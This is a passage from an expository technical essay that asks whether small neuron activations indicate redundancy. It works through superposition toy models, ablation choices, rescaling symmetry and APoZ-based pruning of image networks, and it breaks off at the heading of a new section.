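# Whether small activation magnitude identifies redundant neurons under superposition

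## What counts as a small activation and a redundant neuron

An artificial neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the previous layer, computes weighted sums of them, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive sums and sets negative ones to zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, and each position in the list is roughly a neuron. Engineers who prune networks want to know which neurons matter so that they can delete other parts to save memory and computing time. Interpretability researchers, who study how a trained network arrives at its outputs, want to know so that they can set aside the parts that play no role in the behaviour under study.

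Both groups have relied on the seemingly commonsense inference that a network can do without a neuron whose activations are small. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) explained the reasoning for image networks. If the units of a layer detect visual features, a unit with small output has detected little, and it is "reasonable to assume" that the task does not depend on it. They listed this as one heuristic among several and recommended a different one. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) point out that pruning and interpretability both assume more broadly that a score separates important components from unimportant ones, and that researchers rarely test this assumption directly.

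Whether small activations identify redundant neurons depends on what "neuron", "small" and "redundant" mean, and each term has several possible meanings.

### Neurons, dimensions and features

A layer's activations on one input form a vector, and each coordinate of that vector is a dimension. A neuron is a dimension whose axis the architecture makes special, usually by applying a nonlinearity to that coordinate alone. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, use the word only in this sense and say that a layer with such dimensions has a privileged basis. Other writers use it more loosely. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, call any output coordinate of an affine map (a weighted sum plus a constant) a neuron, and Eswar and colleagues use the word for a row of a weight matrix.

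The narrow usage is worth keeping because the size of a coordinate means little where the axes are arbitrary. In transformers, the architecture of most current language models, every layer takes input from and adds to a running vector called the residual stream. No nonlinearity acts on its coordinates one by one. Elhage and colleagues give the argument for word embeddings, which also lack such a nonlinearity. If the vector is multiplied by any invertible matrix $M$, and then by $M^{-1}$ before the next weights are applied, its coordinates change but the model's outputs stay the same. For example, if the vector on some input is (5, 0), the second coordinate looks dispensable, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees can turn the same state into about (3.5, 3.5), where neither coordinate is small. Rotating the axes of a ReLU layer this way would change the function. However, its neurons can still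 be reordered, and each can be rescaled by a positive factor if the next weights compensate, so the size of a neuron's activation is still partly arbitrary.

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually hypothesized to correspond to a direction in activation space. If features 1 and 2 are active with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, the activation vector is $x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2$, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are their directions. These directions need not line up with neurons, and they cannot all do so if there are more features than dimensions. Superposition is when a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not orthogonal.

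Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate superposition with three colours in two dimensions. Red is (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2), so the three directions are equally spaced. The green reading is the dot product of the activation vector with green's direction. Pure red therefore gives a green reading of −1/2 although no green is present. This is interference, the unwanted effect of one active feature on the readout of another. A ReLU after the readout removes it here because the error is negative. The arrangement works only if few features are active at once. With at most two colours present, each vector corresponds to one mixture, but with all three at full strength the contributions cancel and both coordinates are zero.

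The gain is much larger in high-dimensional spaces, because the number of almost orthogonal directions that fit in $n$ dimensions grows exponentially with $n$. But superposition makes single neurons hard to interpret. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the typical polysemantic neuron as one that responds to both cats and cars. It matters as much for magnitude that a feature whose direction spans many neurons may contribute only a small amount to each. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small ReLU networks trained on synthetic data, and they thought it very unclear how much would carry over to real networks.

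### Measures of size

On a single input $x$, the magnitude of neuron $i$ is just $|a_i(x)|$. Over a dataset of $N$ inputs one needs a summary, and people use at least five. The signed mean, the mean absolute value and the root mean square (RMS) are

$$\mu_i=\frac1N\sum_x a_i(x),\qquad \mathrm{MAV}_i=\frac1N\sum_x |a_i(x)|,\qquad \mathrm{RMS}_i=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_x a_i(x)^2}.$$

The standard deviation measures spread around the mean, and the share of zeros is the fraction of inputs on which the neuron is silent:

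$$\mathrm{SD}_i=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_x \big(a_i(x)-\mu_i\big)^2},\qquad Z_i=\frac{\#\{x: a_i(x)=0\}}{N}.$$

These do not agree about which neuron is smallest. Take three invented neurons and four inputs.

| Neuron | Activations | Signed mean | Mean absolute value | RMS | Standard deviation | Share of zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 75% |
| B | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0% |
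| C | −4, 4, −1, 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0% |

Pruning by signed mean removes C, which is active on every input. C could not occur in a ReLU layer, where activations are never negative and the signed mean equals the mean absolute value. Pruning by mean absolute value or share of zeros removes A, which we would expect to represent something rare. Pruning by RMS or standard deviation removes B, which never varies and so carries no information about the input, though the next layer may well depend on its constant 2. All five measures also depend on the calibration data, the sample of inputs used to compute them. If the sample omits the fourth input, A looks completely dead.

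The inference also varies in scope. The weakest version claims only that a small activation on one input can be set to zero for that input, leaving the neuron free to fire on the next. A stronger version claims that a neuron with a small average activation can be removed entirely, and a still stronger one claims that, say, the lowest-ranked 30 per cent of neurons can be removed together. Evidence for a weaker claim does not support a stronger one. For example, setting A to zero on the first three inputs changes nothing, because it is already zero there, but deleting A also removes its activation of 6.

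### Redundancy and ablation

Here, a neuron is redundant if removing it, without retraining the rest of the network, barely changes the network's loss on the data of interest. The loss is the number that training reduces. For a language model, it is usually the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens (words or pieces of words) of a text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers often report the exponential of this average, called the perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens, so lower is better.

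The clause about retraining matters. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) pruned three quarters of the hidden units in the last feed-forward layer of a small image transformer and then trained the network for ten more epochs. The network with randomly chosen units removed ended at 85.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 84.6 for the unpruned original, and it beat every network pruned by a deliberate method. These were single runs, so the ordering means little, but accuracy after retraining did not distinguish a good choice of units from an arbitrary one.

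Researchers test for redundancy by ablation, which means replacing a neuron's activation with a constant and measuring the effect. Zero ablation sets $a_i$ to 0 on every input, and mean ablation sets it to the dataset average $\mu_i$. For neuron B, mean ablation replaces 2 with 2 and changes nothing, while zero ablation removes a constant that the next layer was receiving. After mean ablation, one can delete the neuron and keep exactly the same function as the ablated network by adding $\mu_i$ times the neuron's outgoing weights to the next layer's bias.

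*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for the model, not a neutral one. Mean ablation seems more principled because, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) argues, it deletes only the information that varies across the data and keeps what is constant. However, *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that ablating to zero did significantly less damage than ablating to the mean in image classifiers. One possible reason is that the mean can be a value the neuron never takes, as with neuron A, which averages 1.5 but is usually at zero. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) proposes replacing the activation with its most frequent value, and *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) fits the constant instead of assuming one. Anyone who calls a neuron redundant therefore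 has to specify the replacement value as well as the dataset and the loss.

### What removing a neuron changes

The next layer receives $z = b + \sum_j a_j w_j$, where $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, $w_j$ is its vector of outgoing weights, and $b$ is the bias. Zero ablation of neuron $i$ changes $z$ by $-a_i w_i$, which has length $|a_i|\,\|w_i\|$, so the effect depends on the outgoing weights as well as the activation. A neuron with activation 0.1 and outgoing weights of length 50 moves $z$ by 5, while a neuron with activation 10 and outgoing weights of length 0.1 moves it by 1. If $w_i = 0$, the neuron is redundant however large its activation is. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) deliberately builds networks with such neurons, giving them arbitrary incoming weights and zero outgoing weights. It also duplicates neurons and halves the outgoing weights of both copies. One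 copy can then be deleted without changing $z$, but only if the other's outgoing weights are doubled, so neither activation size nor plain ablation identifies the redundancy.

The formula also shows which statistic to use for each type of ablation. Averaged over the data, the squared displacement is $\mathrm{RMS}_i^2\,\|w_i\|^2$ under zero ablation and $\mathrm{SD}_i^2\,\|w_i\|^2$ under mean ablation.

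A displacement matters only if the loss responds to it. Expand the loss $L$ around the current activation:

$$L(a_i=0)-L(a_i)= -\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i}\,a_i+\frac12\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial a_i^2}\Big|_{\xi}\,a_i^2,$$

where $\xi$ lies somewhere between 0 and $a_i$. To first order, then, the change is the gradient times the activation. By the chain rule the gradient is $w_i\cdot\nabla_z L$ (if the neuron feeds only this layer), so it takes in both the length of the outgoing weights and whether they point in a direction to which the loss is sensitive. Suppose one neuron has activation 0.1 and gradient 3, and another has activation 2 and gradient 0.05. The estimated effects are 0.3 and 0.1, and the neuron with a twentieth of the activation matters three times as much.

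The original inference is partly right. If the gradient and curvature stay fixed, the effect of removing a neuron approaches zero as its activation $a_i$ does. But comparing two neurons by activation alone assumes that their gradients and curvatures are about equal, and that assumption needs evidence.

A standard alternative to raw activation magnitude, used by Molchanov and colleagues, is to score a neuron by the absolute value of gradient times activation. They take the absolute value before averaging over examples because the signed products average to nearly zero in a well-trained network. The score can be misleading because it omits the second-order term. For example, if the output is $wa$, the target equals the output, and the loss is the squared error, then the gradient and the score are both zero, but removing the neuron raises the loss by $(wa)^2$. How often this happens in practice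 is an empirical question, and *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) found first-order and second-order scores comparable in the image networks it tested.

The other repair needs no gradients. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced the Wanda score, which applies to single weights:

$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\|X_j\|_2,$$

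the absolute weight from input $j$ to output $i$ times the norm of input $j$ over the calibration data. Their motivation was the mirror image of the present problem. Engineers had long pruned the smallest weights, but some coordinates inside large language models are about 100 times larger than typical ones, so a small weight on a huge input can contribute more than a large weight on a small input. Wanda compares weights only within one output and prunes the lowest in each group. It has no term for how much the loss depends on that output.

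Turning it into a score for whole neurons requires choosing which weights to sum over. Summing over a neuron's outgoing weights gives its activation norm times the size of those weights, which is close to the displacement above. Eswar and colleagues instead sum over the incoming weights of a row, $\sum_j |W_{ij}|\,\mathrm{RMS}(X_j)$. By the triangle inequality, this sum is an upper bound on the RMS of the row's output, ignoring bias. Their score is therefore related to activation magnitude and does not include the outgoing weights.

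Removing many neurons creates a further difficulty because their displacements add as vectors. If a thousand neurons each contribute a displacement of length 0.01, the total has length 10 when they all point the same way, about 0.3 when they are mutually orthogonal, and zero when they cancel. The change in loss also includes cross terms, because the curvature links pairs of neurons. Asiaee encountered this problem when replacing units of a small image classifier with constants. Constants that were each optimal for one unit did poorly when he inserted them all together, and refitting them jointly helped.

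### The same function at a different scale

For any positive $c$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(cx)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. *Path-SGD* (Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro, 2015) uses this property to show that multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and any bias by $c$, and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$, leaves the network's function unchanged. This rescaling multiplies the neuron's activation by $c$, so raw magnitude can change while the neuron's contribution to the network stays exactly the same.

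A neuron with incoming weights 2 and −1, bias 1 and a single outgoing weight of 0.5 has an activation of 6 − 1 + 1 = 6 on the input (3, 1), and it passes on 3. Dividing the incoming weights and the bias by 100 and multiplying the outgoing weight by 100 reduces the activation to 0.06, but the neuron still passes on 3, and its contribution is also unchanged on every other input. Zero ablation therefore has the same effect as before, even though the signed mean, mean absolute value, RMS and standard deviation are all 100 times smaller. The share of zeros doesn't change, because an activation of zero stays zero at any scale. Gradient times activation doesn't change either, because the gradient grows by the same factor that the activation shrinks. Wanda also selects the same weights, because its score, weight magnitude times input norm, is unchanged for the outgoing weights and shrinks by the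 same factor for all the incoming weights in a comparison group.

Gated layers, which many current language models use, have the same symmetry as ReLU layers. A gated neuron's activation is a nonlinear gate multiplied by a linear term, so one can shrink the linear term and enlarge the outgoing weights by the same factor without changing the layer's output.

To test how rescaling affects a pruning rule, Asiaee multiplied each unit in the last hidden layer of trained image classifiers by a random factor between 0.01 and 100 and adjusted the outgoing weights to compensate. He then compared the half of the units the rule would keep before and after, measuring overlap as the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either. In a classifier with 256 such units, the overlap was 0.35 for a rule that keeps the units with the highest variance, and two random halves would give about 0.33.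 When he multiplied the variance by the squared length of the outgoing weights, the overlap was exactly 1.

These networks may be unrepresentative, because Asiaee imposed the scales and ordinary training may keep neurons within a much narrower range. Neyshabur and colleagues give some support for this. They found that standard gradient descent does badly when it starts from very uneven scales, so practitioners have good reason to start with even ones. In one of Asiaee's networks, left as trained, keeping three quarters of the last layer's channels gave 67.2 per cent accuracy when the channels were chosen by variance alone and 67.0 per cent when they were chosen by the corrected score. The symmetry proves that activation size alone cannot determine whether a neuron is redundant, but it doesn't show how closely size and redundancy are correlated in ordinarily trained networks.

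## Two toy models of small activations that matter

The rescaling symmetry lets us construct a network in which a small activation matters. Superposition gives a reason to expect such activations in ordinarily trained networks too, and people make two arguments for this. The first is that features of opposite sign can share a neuron and cancel, which makes the total activation small. The second is that a feature spread over many neurons adds only a little to each one's activation. Both arguments can be checked by hand in very small models, and the cancellation argument is weaker than it sounds. The calculations below are original to this text except where a source is named.

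### How two features come to share one dimension

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to squeeze a list of $n$ feature values into $m$ hidden numbers, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then to recover the list. Each feature is active with probability $p$. An active feature takes a value drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and an inactive one is 0. The network computes

$$h = Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b),$$

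so column $W_i$ is both the direction in which the network writes feature $i$ and the direction in which it reads the feature back. The loss is the squared error, with the error on each feature multiplied by an importance $I_i$ that stands for how much the task depends on it.

The smallest interesting case has two features and one hidden dimension. The network can keep the first feature and drop the second ($W=[1,0]$), do the reverse ($W=[0,1]$), or store both with opposite signs ($W=[1,-1]$), which Elhage and colleagues call the antipodal arrangement. They varied the importance of the second feature from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and $p$ from 1 down to 0.01, training ten networks at each setting. The networks stored both features only when the features were sparse, and the switch between arrangements was abrupt.

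Opposite signs work well because of the ReLU. Suppose only feature 1 is active. Then $h=x_1$, the reading for feature 1 is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)=x_1$, and the reading for feature 2 is $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1)=0$, so both are correct. Errors arise only when both features are active, which happens with probability $p^2$. At $p=0.05$ that is one input in 400, while exactly one feature is active on about one input in ten. In a purely linear network, the reading for feature 2 would be $-x_1$ instead of zero. Under the loss that Elhage and colleagues give for the linear case, with equal importance, sharing the dimension adds twice as much loss as representing the second feature removes. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) derives the loss for the opposite extreme, the limit in which exactly one feature is active at a time. In that limit the antipodal pair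 makes no errors.

Antipodal pairs also appear in larger toy networks. With 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found that training produced two features per dimension over a wide range of sparsity, which they traced to antipodal pairs. They suspected that some of this geometry was specific to their model. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, place antipodal pairs where there are only a few dimensions and a few active features. In networks with 10,000 features, they could predict the loss fairly well by treating the feature directions as nearly random. Independence between features seems to matter less, since Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a similar network on twelve features whose correlations form a cycle, and antipodal pairs still formed when the network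 had between six and ten hidden dimensions.

Strictly, $h$ is a dimension rather than a neuron, because no nonlinearity acts on it. An ordinary ReLU neuron could not represent an antipodal pair, since it would output zero whenever feature 2 was stronger. A gated neuron could, because its output can take either sign. The calculation below therefore applies most directly to dimensions and gated neurons.

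### Removing the shared dimension

Take the antipodal pair with equal importance and no bias, so that $h=x_1-x_2$ and the two readings are $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. The features have the same distribution, so the signed mean of $h$ is 0 for every $p$. Each feature has mean $p/2$ and mean square $p/3$. If they are independent,

$$\mathbb{E}[h^2]=\frac{p}{3}+\frac{p}{3}-2\left(\frac{p}{2}\right)^2=\frac{2p}{3}-\frac{p^2}{2}.$$

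The intact network makes errors only when both features are active, which happens with probability $p^2$. It then subtracts the weaker value from the stronger and reads the weaker as zero, so both readings are off by the weaker value. The square of the smaller of two uniform values averages 1/6, so the expected squared error, summed over the two readings, is $p^2\times 2\times\tfrac16=p^2/3$.

Now set $h$ to zero on every input. Both readings become 0 and the error is $x_1^2+x_2^2$, which averages $2p/3$. Removal has multiplied the error by

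$$\frac{2p/3}{p^2/3}=\frac{2}{p}.$$

| Probability $p$ | RMS of $h$ | Intact error | Error after zeroing $h$ | Error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.00003 | 0.0067 | 200 |
| 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.0008 | 0.033 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.013 | 0.13 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.083 | 0.33 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 2 |

At $p=0.05$, removing this dimension multiplies the error by 40, even though every measure of size makes it look dispensable. Its signed mean is 0, its mean absolute value is 0.048, its RMS is 0.18, and it is inactive on 90 per cent of inputs. Mean ablation has the same effect as removal because the mean is zero.

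Zeroing $h$ does almost as much damage even if the network adjusts its biases to output each feature's average value. The error after removal falls only from 0.0333 to 0.0321, which is still 38.5 times the intact network's error. The remaining error is exactly the variance of the two features, and Guo and colleagues derive the same error for any feature that their networks do not represent.

By contrast, mean ablation can remove a constant neuron, like neuron B in the earlier table, without changing the output. If the neuron's activation is always 1, its mean square is about 31 times that of the antipodal dimension, and ranking by signed mean, mean absolute value, RMS or share of zeros would keep the neuron and remove the antipodal dimension. Only ranking by standard deviation would correctly remove the constant neuron first.

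Activation size is still useful here. The factor of 40 is large partly because the intact network was so accurate. In absolute terms, removing the dimension raises the error by $2p/3-p^2/3$, which is 0.0325 at $p=0.05$, and the mean square of $h$ is 0.0321. So for antipodal pairs with the same weights and the same importance, the mean square is a good guide to the damage, at least when the features are sparse. Someone who had to remove ten of a hundred such pairs could sensibly choose the ten with the smallest RMS.

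The guide fails once importance varies. Suppose one pair has $p=0.05$ and importance 1, and another has $p=0.005$ and importance 100. The second pair's dimension has an RMS of 0.058, about a third of the first's. Removing it leaves a weighted error of 0.33, ten times the error from removing the first. This difference can't be detected from the activations, because importance appears in the loss but not in $h$.

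### How much cancellation shrinks an activation

It's tempting to explain the example by saying that $h$ is small because its two features cancel. That is true of the signed mean, which would be $p$ if both features had positive weights and is 0 with opposite signs. For the mean square it is mostly false. If the two features never overlapped, the mean square of $h$ would be the sum of theirs, $2p/3$. Overlap removes $p^2/2$ of this, a fraction

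$$\frac{p^2/2}{2p/3}=\frac{3p}{4}.$$

At $p=0.05$ the fraction is 3.75 per cent, so the RMS falls by less than 2 per cent. The activation is small on average because its features are rare. Sharing the dimension raises its RMS to 0.18, from the 0.13 it would have if it were dedicated to just one of them.

At $p=1$, cancellation removes 75 per cent of the mean square, but storing the sum of the two features gives a lower error than storing them with opposite signs. With weights $W=[1/\sqrt2,\,1/\sqrt2]$, both readings equal the average of the two values, and the expected error is $p/3-p^2/4$. The antipodal error, $p^2/3$, is lower only when $p$ is below 4/7. At $p=4/7$, cancellation removes 43 per cent of the mean square and about a quarter of the RMS. This comparison fits an exact solution, ignoring biases, that Tom McGrath contributed as a comment on the paper by Elhage and colleagues. He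 found that the two weights become similar instead of opposite when both features are important and not very sparse. Cancellation is therefore strongest in the range where training least favours an antipodal pair.

The general formula shows when it can matter. For any number of features with weights $w_i$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(h)=\sum_i w_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_i)+2\sum_{i<j}w_iw_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_i,x_j).$$

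If the features are independent, every covariance is zero and the weights enter the variance only as squares, so their signs don't affect it. For example, $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$ have the same variance and differ only in their mean. A neuron that receives 100 independent features at $p=0.05$, half with weight 1 and half with weight −1, has a signed mean of 0 but an RMS of 1.27, about seven times that of the antipodal pair. Packing more features of opposite sign into one neuron makes its typical activation larger, unless the weights shrink.

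Only correlation can reduce the variance. Positively correlated features reduce it when their weights have opposite signs, and negatively correlated ones when their weights have the same sign. For example, two features might always switch on together but with independent strengths. Storing them antipodally gives $h$ a mean square of $p/6$, a quarter of what it would be without overlap. But the error with $h$ intact is then $p/3$, and removing $h$ only doubles it, so the dimension represented the features poorly even before removal. Storing their sum instead gives an error of $p/12$, a quarter of the antipodal error.

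Trained toy networks behave as this comparison suggests. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks put correlated features in orthogonal directions where they could, put them side by side where they could not, and collapsed them into their sum when space ran out. The networks gave opposite directions to features that never occur together. For such features $x_1x_2$ is always zero, so nothing cancels. Prieto and colleagues found something similar with more realistic data. They trained networks to compress lists of which words appear in passages of Wikipedia text. Words that often occur together ended up in similar directions, so that "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas" instead of interfering with it. Where two such directions overlap on a neuron, their contributions tend to have the same sign and make the activation larger. Their networks do contain a case of cancellation. The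 twelve months lie roughly on a circle, so their combined effect on "Christmas" cancels when all twelve appear, but few passages name every month.

What about a single input on which large contributions do cancel? If $x_1=x_2=0.8$, then $h=0$, both features are read as absent, and the squared error is 1.28. It seems natural to say that this zero hides two strong features and that we should therefore leave it alone. But the next layer receives only $h$. It can't tell this zero from the zero on an input with no active features, and setting $h$ to zero changes nothing. The information was lost when the two contributions were added, before any pruning. If $h$ is zero on every input, then the neuron really is removable, however large the contributions were that went into it. (Cancellation between the effects of different units is another matter, because there each activation can be large.)

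So the antipodal pair is good evidence against removing a neuron just because its average activation is small, but it gives no reason to keep an activation that is exactly zero on the current input.

### A feature spread over a thousand neurons

The argument from spreading is stronger, and it also gives reason to doubt that small activations on a single input can be ignored. Suppose a feature at full strength produces an activation of $1/\sqrt{1000}\approx 0.0316$ in each of 1,000 neurons, and the next layer sums these activations with a weight of 0.0316 on each. Each neuron contributes only 0.001, but the sum is 1.

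Deleting one neuron reduces the reading from 1 to 0.999, so that neuron is redundant by any reasonable standard, as is each of the other 999. But setting every activation below 0.1 to zero removes all 1,000, and the reading falls to 0. A feature of the same strength on one dedicated neuron, with activation 1 and readout weight 1, would pass the threshold. The two activation vectors have the same length, and the threshold treats them differently only because they align differently with the neurons.

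If the correct reading is 1, removing $k$ of the neurons gives a squared error of $(k/1000)^2$, so the error from removing one neuron is a poor predictor of the error from removing several together.

| Neurons removed | Reading | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999 | 0.000001 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1 |

Adding up the errors from removing each neuron separately predicts a total error of 0.001 from removing them all. The true error is 1, a thousand times larger. Because the contributions are fully aligned, removing all the neurons causes a shortfall a thousand times larger than removing one, and squaring makes the error a million times larger. A group of neurons can therefore matter even when each one is redundant on its own. No ranking of the neurons would help, because they are all identical.

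The value 0.0316 is plausible because a random unit vector in 1,000 dimensions has coordinates of about that size. In the wide networks that Guo and colleagues trained, every feature got a vector of nearly equal length once there were enough dimensions, and these vectors overlapped about as much as random ones would. Features may spread less evenly over true neurons, where a nonlinearity gives them some reason to line up with the axes. In the smallest networks with a ReLU hidden layer that Elhage and colleagues studied, which had ten features and five neurons, the sparsest features ended up on just two neurons each.

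The example is also extreme in having only one active feature. Suppose many features share the same 1,000 neurons, each written with a weight of +0.0316 or −0.0316 on every neuron, with the signs drawn at random, and read back with the same weights. With one, two or three features active at full strength, no neuron can reach 0.1, so the threshold still zeroes every activation. With ten, the RMS activation is 0.1. The threshold then zeroes about 66 per cent of the activations, but each active feature keeps about 84 per cent of its reading on average, because an activation passes the threshold only when most of the active features contribute to it with the same sign. Permanently deleting an arbitrary 66 per cent of the neurons would leave only 34 per cent of the reading. Choosing the neurons by average activation would do no better, since they all have about the same average over many inputs.

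The damage the threshold does therefore depends on how crowded the layer is, and crowding also causes interference. Guo and colleagues approximate the interference on each reading as random noise whose variance is proportional to the number of active features. With ten features active over 1,000 neurons, this noise has a standard deviation of about 0.1, enough to matter for a weakly active feature.

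Superposition isn't the only possible reason for spreading. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira et al., 2025) mentions that noise during training, such as dropout (which silences neurons at random), can force a network to encode the same information redundantly. In the thousand-neuron example, any 500 neurons would suffice if retraining doubled their readout weights. Without retraining, removing the other 500 halves the reading, so they are not jointly redundant.

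Some indirect evidence suggests that language models rely on small, spread-out activations. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) tested an activation function meant to discourage superposition, $x\cdot\mathrm{softmax}(x)$. The function exponentiates every input in the layer, then multiplies each original input by its exponential's share of the total. This leaves a large value on one neuron almost intact but shrinks a value spread over several, so (4, 0, 0, 0) stays about the same while (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). Models with this function performed like ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. The loss in performance disappeared when the function was followed by layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the vector and divides by its standard deviation.

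Their explanation is that normalisation may allow superposition to be "smuggled through in smaller activations". For example, the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 0) leave the activation function as vectors of length 3.8 and 0.5. After normalisation (leaving out its learned scale), both have length 2. A fixed threshold of 0.5, applied before the normalisation, would keep the concentrated vector and delete the spread one, although the next layer would have received both at the same length. In such a model, an activation's size matters relative to the others on the same input. Still, the researchers offer smuggling as only part of the reason for the recovery. They had added the normalisation to fix problems with scale and optimisation, and fixing those may also have contributed.

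### Weak activations of one neuron

A neuron with a fairly large average activation can still activate weakly on some inputs. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 40 ReLU neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features of decreasing importance. At intermediate sparsity, many neurons had a large weight for one primary feature and smaller weights for one or more secondary features. Such a neuron's strongest activations come almost entirely from its primary feature, and they describe its weaker activations as "much more polysemantic". They noted that this matched earlier observations of language models, in which many neurons look interpretable at their strongest activations but respond to other things when they activate weakly.

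In some of these networks they found a more elaborate pattern, which they call asymmetric superposition. A neuron stores one feature with weight 2 and another with weight −1/2, and the corresponding output weights are 1/2 and 2. When the first feature is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, and it contributes $2\times\tfrac12=1$ to the first output. Features can be negative in the absolute-value task, and when the second feature is −1, the activation is only 1/2, but it contributes $\tfrac12\times2=1$ to the second output. A rule that zeroed activations of 1/2 or less would delete the second feature completely, but the first only when its strength was 1/4 or less.

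This is a stronger counterexample than the rescaling symmetry, because putting every neuron on a common scale would not fix the threshold. The large and small activations belong to the same neuron, so rescaling doesn't change their four-to-one ratio. The pattern does require another neuron to suppress the $2\times2=4$ that this neuron also sends to the second output when the first feature is active.

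The remark about weaker activations suggests that setting a neuron's activations below a threshold to zero should mostly spare its primary feature and mostly hurt its secondary ones, along with weak instances of the primary feature. Judging the pruned neuron by the inputs that activate it most would show no change. *Softmax Linear Units* judged neurons this way, but its researchers later became more pessimistic about the method, because a neuron that responds to one thing when strongly active may well respond to several otherwise.

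However, a weak activation that reflects many features isn't necessarily important. As the features in these networks became sparser, the first neurons to become highly polysemantic were those representing features of low importance, so zeroing the weak activations might do little harm on average. The harm could also be concentrated on a few rare inputs and barely affect the average. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* adds that what a neuron's activation contributes depends on the context, so the same weak value might be needed on one input and be harmless interference on another. The remark also doesn't cover neurons whose average activation is low. Such a neuron may respond strongly and unambiguously to a single rare feature and be inactive the rest of the time.

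## Pruning image networks by how often neurons are silent

Engineers first tested the inference on a large scale in 2016, on networks that classify images. *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks* (Vadera and Ameen, 2021) lists examples of pruning by magnitude from the late 1980s, but image networks had since grown to over 100 million parameters, too many for small devices. Superposition was not yet part of the discussion, since Elhage and colleagues did not publish their toy models until 2022.

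Most layers in these networks are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides each of its filters (small grids of weights) over the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. The results from one filter form a channel, also called a feature map. Pruning a filter deletes its whole channel, so "neuron" below means a channel in a convolutional layer and a single unit in a fully connected one.

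### Counting zeros

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2016) noticed in *Network Trimming* that many neurons in large image networks output zero most of the time. They measured this with the average percentage of zeros (APoZ), the share of zeros after the ReLU across all images and all positions in a channel.

"Network Trimming" measured each neuron's average percentage of zero activations (APoZ) on 50,000 images for VGG-16, a standard classifier with 13 convolutional and three fully connected layers. It reported 631 neurons with an APoZ above 90 per cent, about 5 per cent of the network's 12,416 hidden neurons. Layer averages ranged from 31 per cent in the second convolutional layer to 93 per cent in the last convolutional layer.

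Hu and colleagues reasoned that a neuron whose output is mostly zero contributes very little to later layers. But APoZ does not measure how strongly a neuron fires when active, or what it responds to. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 14 × 14 = 196 positions, so a channel that fires at a single position in every image has an APoZ of 99.5 per cent. A channel that fires everywhere in one image out of 200 has the same APoZ, and either channel could be important.

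They measured APoZ, deleted the neurons whose score was more than one standard deviation above their layer's mean, retrained the network starting from the surviving weights, and repeated the process. Because the threshold is relative, it selects about 16 per cent of a layer (if the scores are roughly normal) whether or not the layer has redundant neurons. They applied this procedure to VGG-16 and to LeNet, a small network for recognizing handwritten digits.

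| Network, layers pruned and round | Total reduction in parameters | Accuracy before the round | Just after pruning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, two layers, first | 1.41× | 99.31% | 98.75% | 99.29% |
| LeNet, two layers, fourth | 3.85× | 99.25% | 96.75% | 99.26% |
| VGG-16, two layers, first | 1.19× | 68.36% | 64.09% | 71.17% |
| VGG-16, two layers, sixth | 2.59× | 70.64% | 69.29% | 70.44% |
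| VGG-16, eight layers, first | 1.25× | 68.36% | 25.96% | 69.55% |

VGG-16 lost more than half its parameters and became more accurate. But Hu and colleagues report no extra training for the original network, so the pruned network's additional training might by itself explain the gain in accuracy.

Accuracy before retraining is more relevant to redundancy. The sixth round of pruning on two layers of VGG-16 removed 284 neurons and lowered accuracy by 1.35 percentage points before retraining, so those neurons were at least close to redundant for overall accuracy. Pruning eight layers at once lowered accuracy by 42 points, so those neurons were clearly not redundant as a group, even though retraining brought accuracy back above its starting level.

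### What retraining hides

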